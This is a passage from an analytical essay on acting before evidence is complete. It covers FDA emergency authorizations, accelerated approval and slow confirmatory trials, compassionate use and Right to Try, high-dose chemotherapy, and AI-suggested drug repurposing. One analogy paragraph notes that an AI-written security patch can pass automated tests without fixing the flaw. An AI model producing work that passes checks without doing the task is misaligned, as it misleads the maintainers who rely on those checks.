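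The difference can be expressed in two ways:

- **Relative reduction:** (13.7 − 8.9) / 13.7 = 35%
- **Absolute reduction:** 13.7 − 8.9 = 4.8 percentage points, or about five patients in every 100

When the FDA authorized plasma on 23 August 2020, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told a press conference that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. That was impossible on these figures, because only about 14 in every 100 had died even in the group that did worst. Hahn had mistaken the relative reduction in deaths for an absolute one, which made the benefit seem seven times as large. Doctors and statisticians objected at once, and Hahn conceded the next day that the criticism was justified.

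Even "five in every 100" is an overstatement. Both groups received plasma, so the figures cannot show how either would have done without it. Patients who got high-antibody plasma may also have differed in other ways.

The announcement came on the eve of the Republican convention. The day before, Trump had accused people at the FDA of delaying treatments until after the election. Senior scientists at the National Institutes of Health, including Anthony Fauci, had already urged the agency to wait for better evidence, according to the *New York Times*. Hahn maintained that career scientists had made the decision.

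Large trials later found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients in general. In February 2021 the FDA limited its authorization to plasma with high antibody levels, mainly for patients early in their illness. An American trial later gave some support for keeping that option, finding that early treatment kept some people out of hospital.

### Antibody tests

Antibody tests are meant to show whether someone has had the coronavirus. On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell them without prior review, provided that they checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and stated that it had not reviewed them. Critics had recently blamed the agency for delaying tests that detect current infections, and it was trying not to hold up testing again. Well over 100 antibody tests reached the market, some with false claims of FDA approval.

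The FDA did without evidence that was easy to get. Blood samples taken before the pandemic cannot contain antibodies to the new virus, so any positive result from one is a false positive. That spring, scientists in California tried about a dozen antibody tests on such samples and found false positive rates from zero to about 16%.

If few people have had a disease, most positive results from an antibody test with a 16% false positive rate can be wrong. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the disease, and that the test detects 45 of them. It also gives 152 of the other 950 a positive result, so more than three-quarters of the positives are wrong. Even with a 5% false positive rate, about half would be wrong. People who wrongly think they are immune may stop taking precautions.

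In early May the FDA told companies to apply for authorization within ten business days and set minimum standards for accuracy. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, two officials responsible for the earlier policy, later conceded that it had been flawed. Delay would have done little harm, since an antibody test does not treat anyone and few Americans had recovered from COVID-19 in March. This is a clearer case of eroded scrutiny than hydroxychloroquine.

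### When authorization gets in the way of the trial

In principle, patients can use an authorized drug while a trial tests whether it works. For the outbreak drug, this would be better than using it without a trial or waiting for one. Suppose a fifth of the possible benefit and a fifth of the possible harm come in the first ten weeks. Authorizing the drug at once and withdrawing it if the trial fails would then save about 229 lives on average, compared with 207 for waiting.

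But patients who can get the drug from any doctor may not agree to join a trial that gives them only a 50% chance of getting it. Hospitals may also lack the staff or supplies to run the trial while giving the drug to other patients. If authorization stops the trial, the average falls from 229 lives to 90. Authorizing the drug early is then worthwhile only if the trial has at least a roughly 85% chance of finishing on time.

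The FDA tried to protect trials of hydroxychloroquine by authorizing the drug only for patients who could not join a trial. Authorization could also have helped the trials, because heavy prescribing had made the drug hard to obtain for research and the government was releasing its own stock.

For plasma, the access programme may have been a bigger obstacle than the authorization because it began months earlier. If one in ten of its patients had joined a randomized trial, with half of them receiving plasma, researchers could have reliably detected a fall in the death rate from 25% to about 22%. But some hospitals that could give plasma may not have been able to run a trial. Gustafson and colleagues set out to estimate how many could have done both.

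Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, dispute that authorizations discourage trials. They count 18 randomized trials of plasma after the authorization, up to September 2021, and only two before it. Joyner led the Mayo Clinic programme, so he has a stake in the answer. The count is weak evidence because the later period was more than twice as long and researchers had had more time to organise. It shows that research on plasma continued after the authorization, but not how many patients turned down a trial because they could get plasma without one.

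### Urgency, politics or missing data?

More time would not have fixed all of these decisions. In March 2020 there was very little evidence about hydroxychloroquine, and a two-week delay would not have produced a large trial, though it might have given pharmacologists time to find the dosing error. Trump's role is harder to judge. Other countries recommended the drug and American doctors were already prescribing it, so the FDA might have authorized it without pressure from him.

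By August, good evidence about plasma was lacking partly because earlier choices had let tens of thousands of patients receive it with no control group. Patients also had little to gain from a quick authorization, since they could already get plasma through the access programme. Political pressure therefore explains the timing more convincingly than medical urgency does, though this doesn't prove that the FDA's scientists would have refused a month later. Neither explanation is needed for the antibody tests, because the FDA could have had the data within weeks and chose not to ask for it out of fear of being slow.

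### The case for acting early

The best defence of emergency authorization is that officials can reverse it. The FDA authorized a familiar drug for very sick people at doses within the range on its existing label, told doctors to prefer clinical trials, and withdrew the authorization after 79 days. The drug turned out not to work, but a low standard of evidence may still have been right in March, as with the drug that needed only a 5% chance of working.

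The reversal could have been faster. The FDA warned about heart problems on 24 April but waited more than seven weeks to revoke the authorization. It also relied heavily on a British trial, because the 1,763 American reports could not have shown whether the drug worked. If British doctors had given the drug to everyone who wanted it instead of testing it, the American authorization might have lasted much longer.

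## Approving first and confirming later

*Accelerated approval* is an American scheme meant to guarantee a later test like the British trial of hydroxychloroquine. The FDA approves a drug early, on weaker evidence than usual, and the company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to test whether the drug helps patients. The agency created the scheme in 1992, when AIDS was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year and patients had long campaigned for faster access to drugs. By the end of 2023, its drug centre had approved 307 drugs this way, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

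### Early approval in exchange for a later trial

The scheme saves time by using a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as longer life. In trials of AIDS drugs, researchers could count the immune cells that the virus destroys long before they could compare deaths. Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs, and the usual surrogate is the *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. Another is *progression-free survival*, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. The law requires an effect on the surrogate to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but neither Congress nor the FDA has defined how likely that is.

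If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company never runs it properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval. In 2020, for example, the FDA gave accelerated approval to lurbinectedin, sold as Zepzelca, for adults whose small cell lung cancer had spread and then grown during or after chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival and that the FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, six years after granting it. Zepzelca is still approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

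Accelerated approval can get a drug that works to patients much sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 cancer indications that the FDA converted from accelerated to regular approval. An *indication* is the use of a drug for a particular disease and group of patients, so one drug can have several. The median time between the two approvals was 3.1 years.

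### Weak surrogates, late trials and slow withdrawals

A drug can shrink a tumour for a few months without changing when the patient dies, and its side effects can cancel out any gain. The first trials are also small, with a median of 143 patients in Tibau and colleagues' sample, and 70 of the 102 trials had no comparison group. Without one, researchers can still measure how well a drug shrinks tumours, because tumours seldom shrink on their own, but they can't tell whether it helped patients live longer.

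After approval, the company is already selling the drug, so it has less reason to hurry and a lot to lose if the trial fails. Recruiting patients can also get harder once the drug is available outside the trial, as with emergency authorizations. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* notes that some confirmatory trials had no final plan or no patients more than a year after approval. The inspector general found in 2022 that more than a third of the drug applications with unfinished trials had passed their original completion dates, four of them by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021. Delays also occur beyond accelerated approval, and Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many FDA-ordered studies of drugs and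 medical devices behind schedule or overdue.

A drug can stay on the market for years after its confirmatory trial fails. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent premature birth, because it had reduced births before a certain week of pregnancy. The confirmatory trial failed in 2019, including on that same measure. An advisory committee then voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The company refused to withdraw the drug, saying that it filled an unmet need and deserved more study. The FDA announced in October 2020 that it intended to withdraw approval, but the hearing did not take place until two years later. A second committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the drug lost its approval in April 2023.

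A company seeking approval has to show that its drug works, and any delay keeps the drug off the market. Once the drug is approved, the company can keep selling it while fighting its withdrawal.

### More conversions than confirmed benefits

In *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), Ian Liu and colleagues checked how 46 cancer indications had fared more than five years after the FDA gave them accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. They counted longer survival or better quality of life as a benefit.

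| What the confirmatory trials showed | Indications | What happened to the approval | Indications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit | 20 (43%) | Became a regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| No benefit | 19 (41%) | Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| No results yet | 7 (15%) | Still pending | 7 (15%) |

At least nine of the 29 conversions must therefore have happened without a demonstrated benefit, mainly because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023, and found that only 19 rested on longer survival. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a cancer research association's report on the study, adds that 44% of conversions relied on progression-free survival and 14% on tumour shrinkage, and that one drug was converted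 despite a negative trial.

Slower tumour growth can help a patient, for example by postponing pain or another round of chemotherapy. But tumour shrinkage is the same kind of evidence that justified most of the early approvals, so using it again confirms very little. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, pointed out that the FDA also loses much of its leverage after conversion, because it is then harder to make a company finish further trials or to withdraw the drug.

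The confirmatory trial may not test the drug's original use. In 62% of conversions, the regular approval was for a different indication, often an earlier stage of treatment, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. Companies have good reasons to test a promising drug in more patients, but if the trial fails in the new group, doctors still do not know whether the drug helps the group already taking it.

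The 43% may be too low, because a trial can miss a real benefit. Patients in the comparison group sometimes switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which narrows the difference in survival. But some of the 20 benefits may be too small for patients to notice. Neither problem explains why drugs without a demonstrated benefit received regular approval.

### Three approvals with most of the benefit

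A scheme with this record could still save many lives. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated its effect on patients on Medicare, which mostly covers Americans aged 65 and over. They studied 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. For each one, they estimated how many patients took the drug before its approval was converted or withdrawn, or before the end of 2020 if neither happened. They then applied the survival differences from clinical trials to those patient numbers.

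About 178,708 patients got early access and together gained 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of five months each. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the total, and most of the others achieved little. The three were nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab and another drug for lung cancer.

| Estimated effect per patient | Indications |
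|---|---|
| Gain of half a year or more | 10 |
| Smaller gain | 35 |
| No gain | 41 |
| Loss | 4 |

Only 45% of the patients took a drug for an indication with a proven survival benefit. The "no gain" row includes some indications with no survival data, which Naci and colleagues counted as zero gain.

Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable. The cost per year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer, where 31,245 patients gained an average of 19 days.

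A policy of early approval can save many years of life even if most approvals save none, because one drug like nivolumab can outweigh dozens of useless ones. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to judge the policy. But the three successes justify the other 87 approvals only if reviewers couldn't have told the two groups apart at the time. If some applications looked weak from the start, the FDA could have turned those down and kept most of the benefit.

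Reviewers can probably tell them apart to some extent. Tibau and colleagues scored the first trials on a European scale of clinical benefit. Drugs with at least an intermediate score took a median of 2.4 years to convert, and those with a low score took 3.8.

The FDA could also keep the drugs that work and withdraw the ones that don't sooner. Three of the six breast cancer indications had a survival benefit, and the FDA converted them to regular approval after an average of 16 months. The others took 36 months to be converted or withdrawn, so most patients with early access were taking drugs that did not extend their lives. If early access had lasted only 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, Medicare would have paid about $179,000 per year of life gained instead of $263,000.

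An industry-funded study estimated a much larger gain of 263,000 years of life, partly because it covered the whole country instead of only Medicare patients. It also left out 47% of the eligible indications and used some evidence from non-randomized studies. Naci and colleagues' estimate leaves out side effects, quality of life and any survival gains after 2022.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial appeared to show slower mental decline and the other did not. Biogen applied for regular approval in July 2020 after working closely with the FDA on the data for a year.

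*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, describes how the FDA handled objections from its own statisticians, who did not think the evidence for the drug was good enough. In October 2020, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office decided that there was no time to resolve the dispute without postponing a meeting of outside advisers. The advisers instead received a document, written jointly with Biogen, that favoured approval. An internal FDA review later found the joint document inappropriate. The FDA decided on the drug seven months after the meeting, so a short postponement would probably have done patients little harm.

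At the meeting, the neuroscience head told the advisers that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". None of the 11 advisers accepted the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. An internal council also gave unfavourable feedback on 7 April 2021. Three weeks later, after nine months of considering regular approval, the FDA told Biogen it was considering accelerated approval instead, with amyloid as the surrogate. It never asked the outside advisers or the council about this. The agency had written in its 2018 guidance that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that a change in amyloid would predict a benefit. It approved the drug on 7 June, and three advisers resigned in protest.

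The FDA had some new evidence by then. Trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, had linked lower amyloid to slower decline, though some of those results were years old. The surrogate later did better than its critics expected. A confirmatory trial showed that lecanemab helps patients, and donanemab received regular approval in 2024. But changing the measure after seeing disappointing results on the original one makes a false approval more likely, because a reviewer who can choose among several measures will often find one that looks good. The urgent need for an Alzheimer's drug was a reason to accept more uncertainty, but it wasn't evidence that amyloid was a good surrogate.

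The planned confirmatory trial of aducanumab will not show whether the drug works, because Biogen ended the trial in 2024, the same year it stopped selling the drug. In 2022, Medicare had restricted coverage to patients in certain trials.

The inspector general's review found similar concerns about the approvals of two other drugs, hydroxyprogesterone caproate and the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, but not about the other 21 it examined. Ten of the 24 drugs were in the sample because people had complained about them, so the true rate of such concerns may be lower than one in eight.

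FDA reviewers thought that eteplirsen raised levels of a muscle protein too little to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre overruled them, partly because the disease is fatal and partly because a rejection might have left the company without money for more research. The FDA approved the drug in 2016. Its confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but had still not shown a benefit by the time of the review. Meanwhile, the agency approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. One reviewer doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier decisions, so the exception made for one urgent case had lowered the standard for later ones.

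### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, set enrolment targets and deadlines, and withdraw a drug through a faster process. Targeted Oncology (2025) reports that the agency considers a trial under way if it has a target completion date, is making progress and has begun to enrol patients. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, the FDA also said it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial is not feasible.

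These changes are sensible, but the law allows the FDA to require an early start without obliging it to. *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* still describes the FDA's policy as draft guidance. The law also created an internal council to keep decisions consistent. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council, a step that might have caught a late change like the one for aducanumab. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

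Tibau and colleagues' results suggest that an early start helps. Indications with a trial already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert, compared with 5.6 years for the rest. But companies may start sooner when they have more confidence in a drug, so forcing every company to start early might not save as much time. Even without the new law, four-fifths of the trials in the sample had started before approval.

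Slow confirmation is a warning sign. Indications with a proven survival benefit took a median of 2.2 years to convert, and the others took 3.7. This makes sense because a large benefit shows up sooner in a trial and a company with good news has an incentive to report it. A third of the 102 indications had a survival benefit, but the paper's figures imply that at most about a fifth of the indications still unconverted after 3.4 years had one. Patients and doctors can take a delay into account long before the trial ends, although some good trials are slow because the disease is rare or progresses slowly.

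### Cancer drugs that never owe a confirmatory trial

The 2022 law does not address drugs that receive regular approval based on a surrogate. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 by Brian Shkabari and colleagues. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated approvals. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates, many of them for new uses of existing drugs, and the companies had no duty to confirm a benefit afterwards.

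The evidence has also become weaker. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share of approvals that relied mainly on overall survival fell from 40% to about 19%, while the share that relied mainly on tumour response rose from 10% to about 43%. The share based on trials with no comparison group rose from 13% to 37%.

Some surrogates are good enough for regular approval, and a drug already proven in one cancer may need less evidence in a closely related one. But Shkabari and colleagues are right that regular approval removes a safeguard. Accelerated approval at least puts on record that someone still has to find out whether the drug benefits patients. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier study of drugs approved on surrogates from 2008 to 2012, which found that 86% had either failed to extend survival or had an unknown effect on it after a median of about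 four and a half years on the market.

### How long a mistake can last

The later check matters because the expected harm from early approval grows with each year a bad drug would stay on the market. Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of working, saves 100 lives a year if it works, and causes 30 deaths a year if it doesn't. If a confirmatory trial takes three years, approving the drug early rather than waiting saves 0.4 × 100 × 3 = 120 lives on average, but loses 0.6 × 30 = 18 lives on average for each year that a bad drug would stay on the market.

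| Years before a bad drug is withdrawn | Average effect of early approval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 66 lives saved |
| 6 | 12 lives saved |
| 9 | 42 lives lost |
| 12 | 96 lives lost |

Whether early approval is a good decision depends on what happens afterwards. A slow confirmatory trial of a good drug does little harm, because patients already have the drug. The harm comes from slow trials of bad drugs, which companies have the least reason to finish.

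Any scheme for acting now and checking later therefore needs three things in place beforehand. The check should already have started, because the people who wanted approval lose interest in checking once they have approval. It needs money and staff that do not depend on the proposer's enthusiasm, or it may be discontinued, as aducanumab's trial was. And somebody must be able to reverse the decision without years of argument, perhaps through an expiring licence like the one Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed.

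With an AI-written security patch, the surrogate is usually a set of automated tests, which a patch can pass without fixing the flaw. A maintainer who releases the patch on that basis should already have someone trying to break it, with time set aside for the work, and should decide in advance which findings would lead to its removal. The maintainer should also make sure the patch can still be removed once other code depends on it. A promise to "monitor" the patch includes none of these steps, and if nobody follows through, the patch will get no checks beyond the automated tests.

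## Untested treatments for patients who cannot wait

Some patients will die before a drug reaches even accelerated approval. In the United States they can ask for *expanded access*, also called compassionate use, which lets a seriously ill patient with no good alternative take an unapproved treatment outside a trial.

The patient's doctor makes the request. The company has to agree to supply the drug, and no law obliges it to. The doctor must also apply to the FDA and the hospital's ethics board, processes that few clinicians know well, according to Weatherwax, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018), in *Development of the expanded access oversight committee at Michigan Medicine*. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, lists four conditions for every request:

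- The disease is serious or immediately life-threatening.
- No comparable or satisfactory treatment is available.
- The potential benefits justify the potential risks.
- Supplying the drug will not interfere with its development.

The condition about development protects future patients, who need the trials to finish.

The FDA usually decides quickly. Peter Lurie, then an official at the agency, told a Senate committee in 2016 that it granted most emergency requests immediately by phone and took a median of four days to decide the rest.

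### What a 99% approval rate means

The FDA allowed 17,806 of the 17,964 single-patient requests it received in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), an article by FactCheck.org. That is 99.1%, the same rate as in 2010 to 2015. Reviewers may be approving requests with little scrutiny, or weak requests may never reach them.

There is good evidence that companies filter requests first. Lurie says they are far more likely than the FDA to refuse. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* found that 76% of the drugs in registered programmes eventually won approval, whereas only 25% to 30% of drugs move on from phase III. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* found that, of 92 programmes for drugs the FDA later approved, 64 began within six months of the company's application for approval,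 when most of the trial evidence was already available. But registered programmes often serve many patients, and a request for one person may involve a much less tested drug.

Filtering explains why most requests should be approved, but it doesn't show that the FDA would catch a bad one. The changes that reviewers make are more informative. In 2017, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb told Congress that staff made meaningful changes to about 10% of requests, such as to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent form. If that rate still holds, they now change about 360 treatment plans a year and refuse about 30, so the approval rate misses most of what the review achieves. Reviewers can also spot dangers that the patient's doctor cannot, because they have confidential data from the company's other patients.

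Urgency may still make a difference. FDA's *CBER Expanded Access Submission Receipt Reports* cover the centre that handles gene and cell therapies, among other products. In one set of figures, the centre allowed all 136 emergency requests for single patients but only 173 of 192 non-emergency ones. At the non-emergency rate, about 13 of the emergency requests would have failed. Reviewers may be more lenient when a patient could die that night, or doctors may ask for better-known products in emergencies. The count may also leave out requests refused by phone, because the paperwork often comes after the call.

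### Taking the regulator out

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients with life-threatening diseases take unapproved drugs without permission from the FDA or an ethics board, if the company agrees to provide them. The patients must have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to join a trial, and the drug must have passed an initial safety trial.

The FDA does not appear to have been the main obstacle, because few drugs have been used under the Right to Try law since Congress removed the need for the agency's permission. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists only 12 drugs used up to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Nobody has published the number of patients. President Trump says the law has saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded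 access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try.

Large companies have little reason to avoid a regulator whose approval they will need later. *Why you can't use your right to try* presents the patients' complaint well: about 13 million Americans have a serious or terminal illness, and the FDA grants only about 2,000 requests a year (the 2019 to 2023 figures suggest about 3,600). Many of the 13 million have approved treatments, but the gap is still enormous, and a faster review would do little to close it because the review already takes only days.

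Removing the regulator also made it harder to learn from patients' results. The law limits how the FDA can use those results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. For all 21 entries in the FDA's summary, the agency did not use the results in reviewing any application to sell the drug.

### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of women with breast cancer had a gruelling treatment that nobody had properly tested. Higher doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells in the laboratory, but they also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors therefore removed some of a woman's marrow or stem cells, gave her several times the usual dose, and then returned the cells.

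Early studies had no comparison groups. Tumours often shrank, and the women seemed to live longer than earlier patients had on ordinary chemotherapy. But doctors chose women fit enough to survive the treatment, and often those whose tumours had already responded to standard doses. These women would probably have outlived the average patient anyway.

Many insurers called the treatment experimental and refused to pay. One of them, Health Net, turned down Nelene Fox, a Californian, and her family raised the money. She had the transplant and died in 1993. That December, a jury ordered Health Net to pay $89 million, and other insurers became much less willing to refuse. The Incidental Economist quotes two researchers, Welch and Mogielnicki, on the decade: "A strong presumption of benefit and equally strong financial interests impeded progress".

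Mello and Brennan (2001), in *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant*, estimate that more than 41,000 patients had the treatment in the 1990s. Other estimates range from 20,000 to 30,000. Meanwhile, the trials could not find enough women. Researchers expected two trials to enrol about 1,000 women in three years, but it took seven, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*. If half of those women were to have transplants, the trials needed about 500 transplant patients. At the average rate implied by Mello and Brennan's figure, hospitals treated that many every six or seven weeks, and about 16,000 women would have had the treatment during the four extra years.

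Of five studies that reported in 1999, three found no significant difference from conventional treatment and a fourth found slower relapse but no significant difference in survival, according to California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER*. In an American trial of women whose cancer had spread, 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on conventional chemotherapy. A later analysis of six trials with 850 such women, summarised by the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, found that the high-dose groups went longer without their disease getting worse but did not live longer overall, and more of them died from the treatment.

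Werner Bezwoda in Johannesburg reported a large survival advantage in the fifth study. His 1995 trial had already given the treatment's supporters their first favourable randomized result. American researchers who hoped to repeat the newer study inspected the records in early 2000. They saw records for only some of the transplant patients and for none of the comparison group. Bezwoda admitted misrepresenting the study, and the university dismissed him. The fraud prolonged hope in the treatment, but the treatment had become popular before Bezwoda published anything about it.

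### "Nothing to lose"

*When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, an essay by a patient advocate, describes the thinking at the time as desperate measures for desperate circumstances. Young women often wanted their children to know they had tried everything, and one transplant unit used this argument in its marketing.

The reasoning treats the harm from a useless treatment, H in the earlier model, as zero, so any chance of success justifies trying it. But the treatment can kill a woman who would otherwise have lived two more years. A transplant registry reported that 22% of breast cancer patients who had the procedure in 1989 died within 100 days, compared with 5% of those who had it in 1995.

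Suppose the treatment, if it works, adds a year to the lives of those who survive it. At 5% mortality, a woman who would otherwise live two years loses 1.2 months on average, so the treatment needs about an 11% chance of working to be worth the risk. At 22% mortality, it needs about a 56% chance. By the mid-1990s the gamble could therefore have been reasonable for some women, even though it failed. Others had cancer that had not spread to distant organs and might have lived for decades with ordinary treatment, so they were risking far more.

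These figures leave out weeks in hospital and lasting side effects. Two of the advocate's friends chose to "go out fighting", and the advocate thinks conventional treatment might have given them longer lives and gentler deaths.

### When an AI suggests the treatment

David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, nearly died of a rare illness called Castleman disease before finding that an existing drug could control it. He now uses AI to look for existing drugs that could treat other diseases, as ponder's *The cure for his rare disease was hiding in plain sight* recounts.

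In February 2025, his team reported on a patient with a severe form of the same disease who had been about to enter hospice care. An AI model had ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, first among about 4,000 existing medicines. The researchers also studied patients' immune cells and found signs that the protein that adalimumab blocks was overactive in severe cases. The patient was still in remission almost two years after starting the drug.

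In March 2025, the *New York Times* described another case. Joseph Coates was dying of POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, and was too ill for a stem cell transplant. His girlfriend emailed Fajgenbaum, who replied the next day with an AI-suggested combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids. Nobody had tested it for that disease, but Coates's doctor agreed to try it. He began to improve within a week and was well enough for a transplant about four months later. The drugs may have saved his life, although the transplant probably contributed to his remission.

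*A new hope*, a Delayed Gratification feature on AI drug repurposing, opens with Jorie Kraus, a two-year-old with a rare genetic disorder called DESSH syndrome. Her parents were amazed when she took her first steps with a baby walker. Children with the syndrome often walk late, so it is hard to tell from her steps alone how much any treatment helped.

American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for a disease it was not approved to treat, usually without permission from the FDA and often without permission from an ethics board. When an AI suggests such a use, the treating doctor may be the only person who checks the suggestion, and may never have seen the disease before.

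How strongly one recovery supports a treatment depends mainly on how often patients recover without it. Suppose a suggested drug has a 5% chance of working, and 40% of patients would recover if it does. If 1% would recover without the drug, a single recovery raises the chance that it works to about 68%. If 20% would recover without it, a single recovery raises that chance to less than 10%.

Even the first of these figures assumes that doctors would have reported the case however it turned out. If 100 patients try useless drugs and each has a 3% chance of improving anyway, there is a 95% chance that at least one will improve. *When AI Gives Dead-End Medical Cases Another Look* (Hembree, 2026) describes a study of AI diagnosis that included the failures. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reanalysed 376 unsolved cases of rare childhood disease and confirmed 18 diagnoses,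 a success rate of about 5%. The three treatment stories don't include the total number of patients treated, so we can't calculate a success rate from them.

### Approval based on a plausible mechanism

One success can be much more convincing if doctors know exactly what caused the disease. A baby known as K.J. was born with a genetic mutation that let ammonia build up in his blood, a condition that often kills in infancy. Researchers designed a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation and tested it in animals. The FDA processed the expanded access request within a week, according to Mondaq's *FDA leadership outlines plausible mechanism pathway for bespoke therapies*. After treatment, K.J. could reportedly eat more protein and needed less medicine. Although the FDA acted quickly, the laboratory work still took months.

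The FDA has since tried to turn this case into a policy. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on individualized treatments for diseases too rare for randomized trials. According to the FDA's announcement, a company should identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment targets it, and confirm that the drug or edit reached its target. The company also needs good records of how untreated patients fare. For regular approval, patients should improve, or show a change in a biomarker already known to predict a benefit. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out that the draft does not create a new approval pathway or change the legal standards.

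A second draft, from October 2026, would let one licence cover many versions of a gene-editing treatment. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that a company could add a version for a new mutation using existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests, often without another trial. The company would still have to check each version for unintended edits. This approach could make treatment possible for patients whose mutation is too rare to support a trial, but it relies on laboratory results to predict what happens in people.

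Both documents are still non-binding drafts, and comments on the second closed on 27 November. The FDA's leadership has also changed, and Gardner (2026) reported the latest appointment on 1 December in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

It is unclear how widely the FDA will apply the policy. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for treatments that suit one patient or a handful. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they warn that FDA leaders have also spoken of using it more widely, including for common diseases. They are right to worry, because high-dose chemotherapy and hydroxychloroquine also had plausible mechanisms. A mechanism is much better evidence when a single known mutation causes the disease and untreated patients almost never improve. For common diseases with many causes, an AI system could probably supply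 a plausible mechanism for hundreds of drugs, most of which would not work. Common diseases also have enough patients for a proper trial.

### What a patient can consent to

Abigail Burroughs was 21 and dying of head and neck cancer when she campaigned for access to cetuximab, then an experimental drug. She died in June 2001, and the FDA approved the drug for that cancer in 2006. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* describes how her death led to the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA. A federal appeals court ruled that patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs.

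That ruling does not settle the moral question. People may refuse life-saving treatment, climb dangerous mountains or give a kidney to a stranger without proving to an official that the risk is worthwhile. The patient lives with both the disease and the side effects. Two patients with the same illness can reasonably disagree about whether a 5% chance of another year is worth a month in hospital, but a regulator has to set one standard for both. A patient with three months left gains nothing from a trial that takes three years. If the doctor and the company are willing to provide the treatment, a regulator who refuses permission makes a dying patient give up a possible treatment for the sake of a caution the patient does not share.

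This is a strong argument for letting people take risks with their own lives, provided they have an honest account of the odds. It is weaker for children like K.J., whose parents decide for them. Patients also cannot consent on behalf of others who need to know whether the treatment works. One woman who chose a transplant outside a trial barely slowed the research, but when thousands did the same, later patients had to choose for years without knowing whether transplants worked, much as patients did with convalescent plasma.

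Nobody has a duty to be a research subject, so a patient who refuses to join a trial does no wrong. But that doesn't mean hospitals and companies should offer the same treatment outside the trial while the trial is short of patients. This conflict between treatment and research mostly disappears for patients who are too ill to join a trial or have no trial to join. Treating them takes nobody away from the research, and their doctors can add to it by reporting the results, including failures.

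## Approving the work of AI agents at high volume

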